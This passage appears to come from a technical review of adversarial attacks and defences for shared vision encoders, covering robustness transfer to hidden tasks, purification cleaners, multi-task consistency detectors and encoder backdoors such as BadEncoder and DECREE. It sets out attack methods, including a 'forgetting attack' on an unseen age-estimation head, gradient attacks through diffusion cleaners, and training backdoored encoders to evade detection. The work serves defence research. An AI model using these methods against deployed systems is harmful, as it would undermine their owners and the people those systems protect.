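This result is hard to reconcile with the 16% that Nern and colleagues found for the same pair of collections, because their attacker had only a fifth of the budget. The two attackers may have altered the images at different stages. Both groups enlarged the CIFAR-10 images, and an attacker who can alter the enlarged image has dozens of times as many pixels to change as one who must alter the small original. Neither group states which kind of attacker it tested.

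The quality of the adversarial training also seems to matter. Both groups also transferred a frozen encoder from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 and tested it against a 20-step attack with a budget of 8. Shafahi and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 17.70%, while Nern and colleagues, who used a newer encoder, measured 42.2%. Ordinary accuracy was almost the same, at 72.05% and 70.9%. The attacks may have differed in their details, but a gap this large suggests that better training for the known task can also protect the unknown one better.

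Shafahi and colleagues also tried non-linear heads, which the theorems do not cover. Extra layers on a robust encoder did not reduce robust accuracy. On an ordinary encoder, a head with five hidden layers raised accuracy under PGD from 0.00% to 6.61%. They suspected that the deeper head was only masking the gradient, and accuracy returned to 0.00% under an attack that avoids this problem. The robust encoder's protection held under the second attack, so it does seem to lie in the features.

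### What retraining the encoder does

A frozen encoder often gives mediocre accuracy on a new task, so many users retrain the whole encoder. Nern and colleagues did this with ordinary images and no adversarial examples. Each cell in the table below gives ordinary accuracy followed by robust accuracy.

| Encoder | New task | Frozen encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9% / 42.2% | 94.2% / 3.9% |
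| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 84% / 56.2% | 95.1% / 40% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 78.5% / 56.8% | 90.1% / 7.5% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 92.4% / 15.8% | 98.6% / 38.4% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 87.2% / 0% | 95.7% / 63.5% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 91.2% / 85.3% | 93.9% / 85.8% |

For CIFAR-10 on the CIFAR-100 encoder, retraining raised ordinary accuracy by 23 points but removed nearly all the protection. A user who checked only ordinary accuracy would have seen a large improvement and missed the loss of protection.

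On the ImageNet encoder, retraining had the opposite effect and improved robustness on the clothing task, Fashion-MNIST. The sensitivity scores match these results, rising from 0.98 to 8.93 for CIFAR-10 on the CIFAR-100 encoder and falling from 53.2 to 9.0 for Fashion-MNIST on the ImageNet encoder. Retraining seems to damage features that were already stable on the new images, but it can help when the images are so unfamiliar that the features were never stable. The improvement on Fashion-MNIST occurred under the much smaller budget of 1/255, so it does not show that ordinary retraining would produce a model that resists stronger attacks.

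To find where retraining damages robustness, Shafahi and colleagues divided a robust network into 17 blocks of layers, reset the last few and retrained those on ordinary images. Retraining only the final layers did not reduce robust accuracy, but it dropped suddenly as they retrained more blocks.

They also found a way to retrain the whole encoder without losing as much. It adds a penalty for moving away from the robust encoder's features:

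minimise *L*(*H*(*B*(*x*)), *y*) + λ‖*B*(*x*) − *B*_robust(*x*)‖

Here *B* is the encoder being retrained, *B*_robust is the original, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The results below are for an encoder transferred from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10.

| Retraining | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no penalty (λ = 0.0000001) | 89.07% | 0.61% |
| λ = 0.001 | 86.15% | 4.70% |
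| λ = 0.005 | 79.35% | 17.61% |
| None (frozen encoder) | 72.05% | 17.70% |

With λ = 0.005, the user gained seven points of ordinary accuracy and lost almost no robustness. The penalty covers all the features, not just those the new head needs, so it might also preserve the protection of other heads. Neither group tested this, as they measured each retrained encoder only on the task they had retrained it for. Those measurements don't cover the danger at the gate, which is that the owner improves the backbone for identification and unknowingly weakens age estimation.

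### Attackers who know only the encoder

Some attackers have only the public encoder and none of the heads that others have added. Researchers call the images they make downstream-agnostic adversarial examples. NRDM, which pushes the features of each image as far as possible from their original values, is an early attack of this kind. Newer versions look for a single change δ that disturbs the features of nearly any image:

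*B*(*x* + δ) ≠ *B*(*x*) for most images *x*, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

One attack, PAP, increases activity in the encoder's early layers, which change little when a user retrains the model. Another, AdvEncoder, trains a generator to alter the fine detail in images. The attacker can compute the change on any convenient set of images and then add it to the victim's images. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* reports that AdvEncoder reduced the average accuracy of 11 undefended encoders at recognising traffic signs from 79.18% to 17.22%.

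This attacker knows about as much as the one at the gate, but makes no attempt to spare the visible tasks.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, first tried existing defences against both attacks, again with traffic signs as the new task. After adversarial training of the head alone, the attacks still changed more than half of the answers on average, because an altered image's features have already shifted by the time they reach the head. Removing 60% of the encoder's parameters lowered accuracy by nearly 30 points and barely weakened the attacks.

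Zhou and colleagues then proposed a defence called Gen-AF, which retrains the encoder in two stages.

1. The user trains the encoder and the new head on adversarial examples for the new task. The encoder learns fifty times more slowly than the head, so that it does not forget what it knows. A penalty keeps the distances between attacked images similar to the distances between the originals.
2. The user works out which layers contribute least to robustness and retrains only those, on ordinary images, to recover accuracy.

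The encoder's learning rate must be low in the first stage. When Zhou and colleagues raised it a hundredfold, ordinary accuracy fell from 77.84% to 24.51%.

*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* reports that Gen-AF raised robust accuracy from 35.58% to 62.28% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%. The starting figures appear to be wrong. The final figures are for an encoder pretrained on ImageNet and used for STL10, a collection of images of everyday objects, but Zhou and colleagues report 81.99% for an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10. They put the undefended ImageNet encoder's ordinary accuracy at 62.81%, so Gen-AF raised it by about six points. The starting robust accuracy is also doubtful, because *Zero-Sacrifice* itself lists 46.23% for an undefended model of this kind. The gain under attack would then be about 16 points instead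 of 27.

Whatever the correct figures are, we can learn little from them about hidden tasks, because Zhou and colleagues tuned Gen-AF separately on each task they tested. That makes it a defence for known tasks. The attacks in their main experiments were also not adaptive, since the attacker computed the change on the public encoder and not on the version the defence had altered.

The results for older defences in the same comparison suggest that such an attack is easy to withstand. A model trained with TRADES, a standard form of adversarial training, scored 50.79% on ordinary images and between 50.40% and 50.95% under five different attacks, so the attacks had almost no effect on its accuracy. Gen-AF's lead over TRADES in robust accuracy therefore mainly reflects its higher accuracy on ordinary images. An attacker who targeted the retrained encoder might produce a different ranking.

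### A defence tuned once

ZePAD, the defence proposed in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense*, comes closer to the hidden-task question because its designers wanted to tune it once and use it for many tasks. It combines three encoders. Two are public encoders, pretrained by different methods and then tuned on adversarial examples. The third trains locally on ordinary images only. Each has its own head, and the final answer is a weighted average of the three. If an encoder's head gives its preferred answer a probability of *m*, its weight is proportional to

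*m* × e^(3(*m* − 0.5))

A head with 90% confidence counts about six times as much as one with 50% confidence. The tuned encoders are expected to be more confident on attacked images, and the local encoder on ordinary images.

The table shows average robust accuracy under the AdvEncoder attack, with a budget of 10/255, for 11 encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10. In the middle column, adversarial tuning used CIFAR-10, and only the heads were trained on the new task.

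| New task | Undefended | ZePAD tuned on CIFAR-10 | ZePAD tuned on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (STL10) | 52.03% | 73.19% | 73.13% |
| Animals (ANIMALS10) | 54.22% | 73.94% | 88.46% |
| Twenty ImageNet classes | 33.15% | 51.34% | 62.48% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 13.11% | 59.47% | 86.97% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 17.22% | 55.00% | 74.93% |

Tuning on another task's dataset did not reduce the gain on STL10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. On the other four tasks, it gave between 58% and 65% of the gain from tuning on the task itself. This is probably the most direct comparison available between a defence built for a task and the same defence built for another. Some of the shortfall comes from lower ordinary accuracy, which on house numbers was 77.12% instead of 94.59%.

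Most of the protection comes from combining the three encoders rather than from the adversarial tuning. In one test on animals, after tuning on CIFAR-10, the full defence raised robust accuracy from 35.46% to 74.71%. Combining the encoders without adversarial tuning raised it to 59.40%. The attacker had computed the change on one encoder, and it had less effect on the other two. A defender gets this benefit on any task, but only while the attacker does not know which encoders to target.

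In a further set of tests, ZePAD was tuned on the test task and the attacker had both public encoders. Average robust accuracy was 86.80% on animals, 52.35% on the twenty ImageNet classes and 80.73% on traffic signs. The traffic-sign average was higher than the one against the less informed attacker. These two averages cover different encoders, but an attacker with more knowledge should not do worse, so the attack may have made poor use of that knowledge. The attacker still did not target the complete defended system, with its local encoder and weighted vote, so ZePAD has been tested on unfamiliar tasks but not against a fully adaptive attacker.

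### Hardening the features without labels

Gen-AF and ZePAD both train on labels for some task. Other defences use no labels and try to keep an image's features from changing under attack. *Robustness Tokens* (Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy, 2025) does this without changing the encoder. It works with vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process each patch as a unit called a token. The defender adds ten secret tokens to every image. Training adjusts only these tokens, so that the features of both ordinary and attacked images point in nearly the same direction as the original encoder's features for the ordinary image.

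The training used only 1,600 ImageNet images. Pulfer and colleagues tested the tokens on classification and segmentation with DINOv2, a public encoder. With its largest version, classification accuracy on attacked ImageNet images rose from 0.9% to 69.9%. The segmentation score under attack rose from 4.2 to 25.7 out of 100 on ADE20K, a dataset not used in the tuning, compared with 47.5 on unaltered images. Segmentation kept a smaller share of its performance than classification did with the largest version, but a larger share with the smallest. The tokens barely lowered performance on unaltered images.

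None of these attacks was adaptive. Pulfer and colleagues call them white-box because the attacker has the original model, but the attacker does not have the defender's tokens. They also kept every altered image close to the original overall, which limits the typical change to about 2.6 steps on the 0–255 scale and makes the attack weaker than its nominal budget of 8/255. They acknowledge that an attacker could train similar tokens and use them to make a better attack. This would take little compute, since the training takes about 200 steps, but it is untested whether the attacker's tokens would resemble the defender's closely enough for this to work.

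*Robust CLIP* (2024) applies the label-free approach to the encoder itself. CLIP, released by OpenAI, represents images in a way that can be compared with text, and many systems that answer questions about pictures rely on it. The method, called FARE, solves

minimise: average over *x* of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖*B*(*x* + δ) − *B*₀(*x*)‖² ]

where *B*₀ is the original CLIP encoder and *B* is the hardened one. This is a min-max problem like ordinary adversarial training, but it contains no heads and no correct answers. The developer therefore does not have to choose which tasks to protect. The quantity it minimises is also close to the sensitivity score, except that it measures distance from the original encoder's features and squares it.

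On ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 4/255, an attack moved the original encoder's features by an average squared distance of 903.8. For the better FARE encoder the figure was 81.9, or about 30% of the distance before squaring. For TeCoA, an earlier method that tunes CLIP using class labels, it was 335.0. Most of that was present without an attack, since TeCoA's features on unaltered images were already at a squared distance of 292.7 from the originals, compared with 47.6 for FARE. Training on labels protects the answers for the chosen classes but lets the features change in other ways, which could harm any existing head that relies on the old features.

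FARE was not tuned for a particular downstream task, and the attack in this test targeted the hardened encoder directly. This made the test more demanding than those for Gen-AF and the secret tokens, but it measured how far the features moved, not whether the answers were wrong. *Robust CLIP* also reports that the hardened encoder works in a larger vision-language model without retraining, with performance close to the original's. It tested that model only on unaltered images because attacking it would have taken too much computation.

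## Experiments: detectors, combined defences and input cleaning

Some defences leave the backbone unchanged and add a detector, which rejects suspicious photographs, or a cleaner, which tries to restore each photograph before the model uses it. These defences suit a developer who downloads a public backbone and doesn't want to retrain it.

Whether such a defence protects the age estimate depends largely on what it takes as input. The forgetting attack leaves the visible answers intact, so a detector that checks only those answers has little evidence of the attack. But the attack has to change the photograph and its features, so a detector that checks either might still detect it. A cleaner processes only the photograph and needs no information about what the model is for.

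### Stacking weak defences

Owners who don't fully trust any of these might install several. He and colleagues tested three such combinations, all on single-task classifiers.

- Feature squeezing simplifies the image in two ways, by reducing the number of colours and by smoothing neighbouring pixels. The classifier judges the original and both simplified versions, and the system rejects the image if the answers differ too much.
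- An ensemble of specialists combines one general classifier with 20 others that each know only some of the classes. Disagreement among them lowers the system's confidence.
- The third combination stacks three detectors that different groups had designed separately. One examines the image, one the network's inner layers and one its final features. Any of them can reject the image.

Feature squeezing had told altered images from ordinary ones with 99.74% accuracy in its designers' tests, but those attackers did not know about the defence. He and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the model and the defence. The attacker looks for a changed image *x*′ that minimises

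‖*x*′ − *x*‖² + *c* × (penalty until the classifier gives the wrong answer)

and adapts the second term to each defence. Against feature squeezing, the search follows the gradients of both the original and the smoothed version. Colour reduction has no useful gradient, because rounding ignores small changes, so the attacker starts from many random points and keeps the images that happen to survive it. Against the three detectors, the attacker treats "altered" as one more class, which wins whenever any detector raises an alarm. An ordinary attack on this enlarged classifier then has to avoid all the detectors at once.

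The table shows the average length of the change the attacker needed, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

| Defence | Images | Change needed without the defence | Change needed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer colours | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 |
| Smoothing | MNIST | 1.38 | 1.57 |
| Feature squeezing (both) | MNIST | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Fewer colours | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 |
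| Smoothing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.205 |
| Feature squeezing (both) | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.601 |
| Specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The attack succeeded on every image against feature squeezing, its two components and the specialists. For the three detectors together, He and colleagues report the size of the change but no success rate.

They describe all these changes as small, which is fair for CIFAR-10, where a change of 0.601, spread evenly, is about 3 steps per colour value on the 0–255 scale. The 4.76 on MNIST is about 43 steps, which anybody would see. Feature squeezing therefore made the attack on digits more conspicuous, although most of that effect came from colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10, the combination seemed easier to beat than colour reduction alone, which is hard to believe because an image that evades the combination should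 nearly always evade colour reduction too. The random search against colour reduction probably missed smaller changes that would have worked.

Combining the detectors added little because the same image often evaded several of them. Images made to evade the detector that examines the image also evaded the final-feature detector 96% of the time and the inner-layer detector 43% of the time. Images made to evade the final-feature detector evaded the other two less often, 21% and 18% of the time.

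The combined defences failed on the one task they were built to protect, so they offer nothing to carry over to hidden tasks and are a reason for caution about stacking. If several defences each have a gap at the age head, an owner who installs them all has no reason to expect that one will cover what another misses.

### What a detector can still see

Feature squeezing and the specialists both look for disagreement about the known task. At the gate, the identity head would name the person in the altered photograph correctly. Smoothing the photograph would tend to bring it closer to the original, which the head also names correctly, so the two answers would agree and the system would accept the photograph. A check on the identity head's confidence, like the one ZePAD uses to weight its encoders, would also miss the attack. These are inferences from how the defences work, since nobody seems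 to have tested them against the forgetting attack.

Detectors that monitor the features are more likely to work. The delta version of the forgetting attack is designed to produce exaggerated features, which may look unusual. But a photograph near the age head's decision boundary needs only a small shift, which would be harder to detect.

A detector's training also affects which attacks it recognises. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) introduced the inner-layer detector that He and colleagues later attacked, a small network trained to tell ordinary images from adversarial examples. It also recognised attacks that were similar to those in its training, or weaker. An owner who trained one on attacks against identity would need it to recognise an attack that deliberately leaves identity intact, and it is unclear whether that counts as similar. Metzen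 and colleagues also designed an attack that fools the classifier and the detector together, and a way of training the detector to counter it.

### Checking whether the tasks agree

A model's outputs for different tasks should be consistent with each other, so inconsistency can be another kind of evidence of an attack. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues, 2022) used this to protect a driving model with one shared backbone and two outputs, a depth map and a segmentation of the scene. The outline of a car, for example, should appear in the photograph and in both outputs.

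1. It extracts the edges from the photograph, the depth map and the segmentation.
2. It measures how similar the edges are in each of the three possible pairs.
3. It flags a pair if the similarity falls below a threshold, and rejects the photograph if at least two pairs are flagged.

Klingner and colleagues set the thresholds so that 5% of ordinary photographs cause a false alarm. They also trained the model to make its edges more consistent, which improved detection. The table shows the share of altered Cityscapes photographs that the detector caught. Strength is the typical change per pixel on the 0–255 scale.

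| Change to the photograph | Strength 2 | Strength 4 | Strength 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attack on segmentation | 37% | 85% | 100% |
| PGD attack on both tasks that also tries to keep the edges consistent | 38% | 83% | 99% |
| Gaussian noise | 49% | 99% | 100% |
| Single-step attack on segmentation | 43% | 100% | 100% |
| Single-step attack, with only the photograph and depth map compared | 35% | 97% | 100% |

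The detector was weaker on a second collection, KITTI, where it caught 71% of PGD attacks at strength 8 but only 5% at strength 2, no more than the false-alarm rate. Klingner and colleagues acknowledge that some PGD attacks at strength 4 or below do a lot of damage without triggering the detector.

The last row of the table is the closest to a test with a missing output. The single-step attack in these tests targeted segmentation, but the detector received only the depth map and still caught nearly every attack at strength 4. (Klingner and colleagues present this as a version for single-task models, so it is not completely clear that the attack was the same.) However, the attack was not designed to spare depth, and damage to segmentation often spreads to depth through a shared backbone.

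The result for Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel at random, suggests another reason why the depth map was enough. The detector caught this noise about as often as it caught single-step attacks, although noise usually does less harm. It did much worse with noise that changes a few scattered pixels a lot, catching only 11% at strength 4. Two of the detector's three comparisons involve the photograph itself, so small, widespread changes to the photograph's own edges may trigger it. If so, it is partly an input detector and could notice an attack on a hidden task even if every visible answer stayed correct. At the gate it would need a different design, because a name and an age have no edges to compare.

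A newer system compares only the outputs. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) pairs a model that draws boxes around objects in street scenes with one that traces the objects' outlines. Two detections match if they overlap enough and have the same label. If the first model finds 10 objects, the second finds 8, and there are 6 matches, the matched shares are 0.6 and 0.75. The consistency score is their harmonic mean, 0.67.

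For one pair of models, the average score was 0.91 on ordinary photographs. With a budget of 16/255, the score fell to 0.10 when an attacker targeted the boxes and to 0.06 when the attacker targeted the outlines. An adaptive attacker who targeted both models and tried to make their answers agree raised the score to 0.52. The detector still ranked an attacked photograph as more suspicious than an ordinary one about 95% of the time.

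This check thus catches an attack on a single task most easily, provided that the checker can see that task's output. Suppose the gate recognises an employee, looks up their date of birth and compares it with the estimated age. The forgetting attack would leave the name right and the age wrong, which is the mismatch the check is meant to detect. The visitor would also struggle to evade the check because they cannot see the age estimate, and the adaptive attacker of Chen and colleagues needed both models' outputs to make them agree.

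If another company runs the age head and the checker never receives that head's answers, the check can compare only the visible tasks, which still agree with one another. The check also needs tasks that constrain each other. Hair colour is almost useless for predicting whether somebody is smiling, so this check would not have helped much with the face attributes that Zhe and colleagues attacked. Chen and colleagues used separate models without a shared backbone. Neither group tried an attack designed to leave one task intact.

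### One cleaner for several tasks

Cleaning offers the clearest test of a defence on tasks it was not built for. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*, trained a network to remove adversarial changes from images without using any labels. Naseer also led the work on NRDM, and the cleaner learns from a closely related attack:

1. The attack distorts an ordinary image's features in a VGG network.
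2. The cleaner receives the altered image and tries to restore it. Its training penalises differences from the original image, mainly in the VGG features but also in the pixels.
3. A second network tries to tell restored images from real ones, which pushes the cleaner to recover realistic texture.

Naseer and colleagues trained the cleaner on 25,000 photographs, then placed it, without further training, in front of a classifier and in front of a model that both detects objects and traces their outlines. The attacker had used other networks to make the changes, which were limited to 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale. All scores are out of 100.

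| Task | No attack | No attack, with cleaner | Attack | Attack, with heavy JPEG compression | Attack, with cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 97.8 | 95.6 | 30.9 | 21.7 | 96.0 |
| Detecting objects | 59.9 | 54.4 | 8.1 | 15.1 | 50.3 |
| Tracing objects | 56.8 | 51.3 | 7.3 | 14.0 | 47.3 |

This experiment directly measured protection on tasks that were not used to build the defence, and the protection was large on all of them. However, on unaltered images the cleaner reduced the classification score by about 2% and the other two scores by 9% or 10%, so an owner who checked only classification could miss the larger drops. Similarly, an owner who checked only identification might not notice that the cleaner had removed fine detail, such as wrinkles, that the age head needs.

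The attacker in this test did not know about the cleaner. In a harder test, the attacker trained a similar cleaner and designed the attack to defeat it using BPDA, an approximation that runs the cleaner normally but replaces it with a simpler function when calculating gradients. The attack succeeded 19.6% of the time against one classifier, compared with 74.2% for a standard attack with no cleaner. But this attacker had neither the defender's cleaner nor the classifier under attack, whereas a visitor at the gate has the real backbone and may be able to download the real cleaner.

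Later tests were less favourable even without that advantage. *NCIS* (2021) found that a simpler smoothing method usually protected classifiers better than Naseer's cleaner when the attacker had access to the classifier itself. *Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations* (2022) introduced an attack that succeeded more often against models behind the cleaner. According to *DASH* (2025), the cleaner is still commonly used as a reference defence.

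### Diffusion cleaners and their falling scores

Newer cleaners use diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced the best-known one, DiffPure. It first mixes the photograph with random noise:

*x*_noisy = √α × *x* + √(1 − α) × noise

A diffusion model then removes the noise step by step. The noise should mask the attacker's small change, and the model, which has learned what natural images look like, should restore only the real content. A smaller α masks the attack better but destroys more of the photograph. Restoration is slow, and the paper rules it out for real-time use.

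The diffusion model needs no labels, so in one sense every task is new to it. But the choice of α can favour some tasks over others. Developers want enough noise to hide an attack while keeping the object recognisable, and a setting that preserves a visitor's identity may not preserve the signs of their age.

DiffPure's early scores were too high because the first tests attacked it with approximate gradients. The cleaner runs a large network many times, and storing every step to calculate exact gradients takes too much memory. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed gradients through a shorter version of the cleaning process. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, obtained exact gradients by saving only the image at each step and recalculating the rest.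 Both attacks also average over many random noise draws. The results are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

| Test of DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original test, with approximate gradients | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, with a shorter cleaning process | 46.84% |
| Du and colleagues, with exact gradients | 45.69% |
| Du and colleagues, combining 50 cleanings of each image | 42.75% |

Another diffusion cleaner, GDMP, scored 75.59% under BPDA but 24.06% under Lee and Kim's attack. DiffPure's revised scores are close to those of free adversarial training with the same budget, though the attacks differed.

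The true figure depends partly on what counts as a failure. Because the noise is random, the same altered photograph may fool the model on one attempt and not on the next. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *DiffHammer* that testing each photograph once ignores an attacker who submits it again. An attack that works 20% of the time has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) allowed for repeated attempts and corrected errors in earlier gradient calculations, and robust accuracy fell below 17.19%. Du and colleagues object that counting the first failure can overstate an attack, and instead judge the combined answer over many cleanings. At the gate, a visitor could present the same altered face repeatedly but would not know which attempt had changed the age estimate.

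Kassis and colleagues also explain that the cleaner fails because the diffusion model is itself a neural network, so an attacker with accurate gradients can steer it into producing an image that fools the classifier. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the random noise in advance and reached a compatible conclusion, that the protection came mostly from the randomness and the cleaner did little to remove the attacker's changes.

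Taking a majority vote over several cleaned copies of an image helped until Kassis and colleagues attacked it with changes that vary smoothly across neighbouring pixels. These changes resemble natural variation in a photograph, so the cleaner tends to keep them, and robust accuracy fell to about zero. The attack limits how different the image looks instead of how much each pixel changes, so this figure is not comparable with those in the table. *TARO* (2026) confirmed the result for two standard diffusion cleaners, which both scored 0.0%. Its own cleaner held up much better in a test on 64 images.

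Newer cleaners may also score lower under longer attacks. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested cleaners on web pages that AI agents read, using an attack that calculates gradients through the defence. When the attack ran for longer on 20 of the pages, one cleaner's accuracy dropped by another 15 percentage points, so the first run had overstated its protection even though the attack was adaptive.

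Evidence that diffusion cleaners work across tasks comes from weaker attacks. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) reports that the same cleaners neutralised both attacks on classifiers and the changes people add to pictures to stop image generators from editing them. However, the attacker in the classification test did not calculate gradients through the cleaner. Du and colleagues found that protection on a new collection of images was limited by how closely they resembled the diffusion model's training images. A gate that receives only face images could achieve a close match by using a diffusion model trained on faces.

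Cleaning does not require the defender to know the hidden task, but getting past it doesn't require the attacker to know the task either. If *P* is the cleaner, the visitor could run the forgetting attack's search through it and solve

minimise the average over random noise of ‖*B*(*P*(*x* + δ)) − target features‖ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

This attack needs the backbone and the cleaner, both of which may be public, but not the age head. It may be harder than attacking a classifier, because the visitor has to bring many features close to their targets through random noise, while an ordinary attacker only has to push one answer across a boundary. No one seems to have published an experiment that tries it.

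## Experiments: backdoors in shared encoders

A malicious publisher can plant a backdoor in a public encoder before anyone has added a head, and an owner who downloads the encoder then has to find the backdoor without knowing which task it targets. Detectors that examine a finished classifier can miss a backdoor aimed at another task. Detectors that examine the encoder don't need a specified task and have done much better, but mainly against backdoors that overwrite all the features at once.

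### How the backdoor reaches a later classifier

Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, showed how such an attack works on images. The attacker starts with a clean encoder, a trigger such as a white square in the corner, and a picture of the class they want later classifiers to output, such as a truck. They then retrain the encoder with three aims:

- any image with the square gets nearly the same features as the truck picture
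- the truck picture keeps its original features
- images without the square keep their original features

Later, a customer freezes the encoder and trains a classifier on clean images. The classifier learns to label features like those of the truck picture "truck", so it also labels any image with the white square "truck". The attacker never tampers with the customer's data or training.

With an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was between 98.64% and 99.73% on three later tasks. Accuracy on ordinary images usually changed by less than one percentage point. The attack worked equally well on public encoders from Google and OpenAI. The attacker has none of the customer's data but chooses a task and a class in advance, so the target task is only partly hidden.

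The attack can fail to produce the class the attacker wants. Jia and colleagues tried three truck pictures from the internet and got success rates of 99.73%, 11.64% and 0.23%. The last two failed because the customer's classifier did not recognise those pictures as trucks. But a ten-class classifier would label about 10% of images as trucks by chance, so 0.23% suggests that the trigger was still pushing nearly every image into some other class.

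Triggered images all have nearly the same features, so any head on the encoder will probably give them all much the same answer, even for a task the attacker did not choose. At the gate, a backdoor aimed at identity could also make the age head estimate the same age for every visitor who shows the trigger. This is an inference, because Jia and colleagues measured the untargeted tasks only on ordinary images.

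### Why a class-by-class search needs the right task

Neural Cleanse, a widely used backdoor detector from 2019, tries to reconstruct the trigger from a finished classifier.

1. The defender picks one class and searches for a patch that makes the classifier put nearly every image in that class. The search adjusts both the patch's position and its appearance, and makes the patch as small as possible.
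2. The defender repeats the search for every other class.
3. The defender compares the sizes of the patches. Forcing an ordinary class usually means covering much of the image, but a backdoored class needs only something like the trigger. An anomaly index measures how far a class's patch stands out from the rest, and a value above 2 counts as a backdoor.

If nine classes each need a patch that covers about 30% of the image and the tenth needs only 3%, the tenth is suspicious. An encoder has no classes to search, so the owner has to choose a task and attach a classifier for it before scanning.

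Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, tested how much this choice matters. They planted a backdoor in an encoder, using a picture of the digit one from a collection of house numbers as the target. They then trained three classifiers on the encoder and scanned each with two detectors, Neural Cleanse and ABS.

| Task of the scanned classifier | Contains the attacker's class? | Neural Cleanse (alarm above 2) | ABS (alarm above 0.88) |
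|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | Yes | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| Everyday objects (STL-10) | No | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | No | 1.49 | 0.36 |

The encoder and the backdoor are the same in every row, so this is close to a controlled test of whether a detector applied to one task can protect another. Both detectors found the backdoor when run on the targeted task's classifier and missed it when run on the other two. The test covers only one encoder, though, and the misses are slightly puzzling. If triggered images have nearly identical features, the trigger should also force the traffic-sign classifier into a single class, and a good enough search should find a small patch that does this. Feng and colleagues do not report how the other two classifiers responded to triggered images.

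Neural Cleanse can miss a backdoor even when it is run on a classifier for the attacked task. Jia and colleagues ran it on classifiers for the tasks they had attacked, and the index was 1.94 for traffic signs, 1.34 for house numbers and 1.25 for everyday objects. It missed all three backdoors, including one aimed at the same digit for which Feng and colleagues detected a backdoor, with an index of 2.18.

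Jia and colleagues also tried two other kinds of defence. One, MNTD, trains a model on many clean and backdoored models to tell them apart. It was right 50% of the time on classifiers, no better than guessing. When they adapted it to examine encoders directly, it was right 52% of the time, though they tested it on only six encoders. They trained it on 200 clean and 200 backdoored examples and acknowledge that more might help, but for encoders, producing each example takes a lot of computation.

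PatchGuard limits how much a small patch can influence an answer and calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy. It reduced the attack's success rate to between 46% and 60%, but that minimum was 0% on all three tasks.

### Searching the encoder itself

Feng and colleagues proposed a detector called DECREE that needs no classes. It looks for the smallest patch that gives all images nearly the same features:

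minimise the size of the patch, subject to average similarity > 0.99

Similarity here is the cosine between the feature vectors of two images, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. On a clean encoder, the average similarity between random images was 0.22, and adding the trigger raised it only to 0.29. On a backdoored encoder, the trigger raised it from 0.24 to 0.99. Making the features of different images agree therefore requires adding a large patch on a clean encoder but only a small one on a backdoored encoder. DECREE reports a backdoor if the patch is smaller than 10% of the maximum possible size.

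(The published formula minimises the part of the image that the patch leaves visible, which would make the patch as large as possible. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), an attack on vision encoders that uses DECREE as a detector, minimises the covered part instead.)

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 encoders. It missed 3 of the 333 backdoored encoders and raised false alarms on 2 of the 111 clean ones. All three missed backdoors used captions instead of a picture as the target. DECREE's search took 15 to 20 seconds, whereas training a classifier for Neural Cleanse to scan took about an hour.

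DECREE needs some ordinary images but no labels. Each of the main tests used less than 10% of the encoder's training data. In one set of tests, 50 images gave nearly the same result as 1,000. Images from a different collection also worked, so a customer who cannot obtain the original training data could still run the check.

These results concern strong backdoors with visible patches. For the attacks that use a target picture, Feng and colleagues kept only encoders on which the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. In separate tests, DECREE missed CTRL, an attack whose trigger is spread over the whole image. It also missed SSLBackdoor, which was less dangerous because it succeeded less than 10% of the time.

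To evade DECREE, an adaptive attacker can train the encoder so that triggered images have less similar features. The table shows what the attacker lost by doing this. A higher weight means the training put more emphasis on evasion.

| Weight on evasion | Attack success | Size of the patch DECREE found | Detected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.73% | 5.6% | Yes |
| 0.5 | 93.60% | 8.4% | Yes |
| 1 | 69.90% | 14.0% | No |
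| 2 | 31.00% | 27.6% | No |

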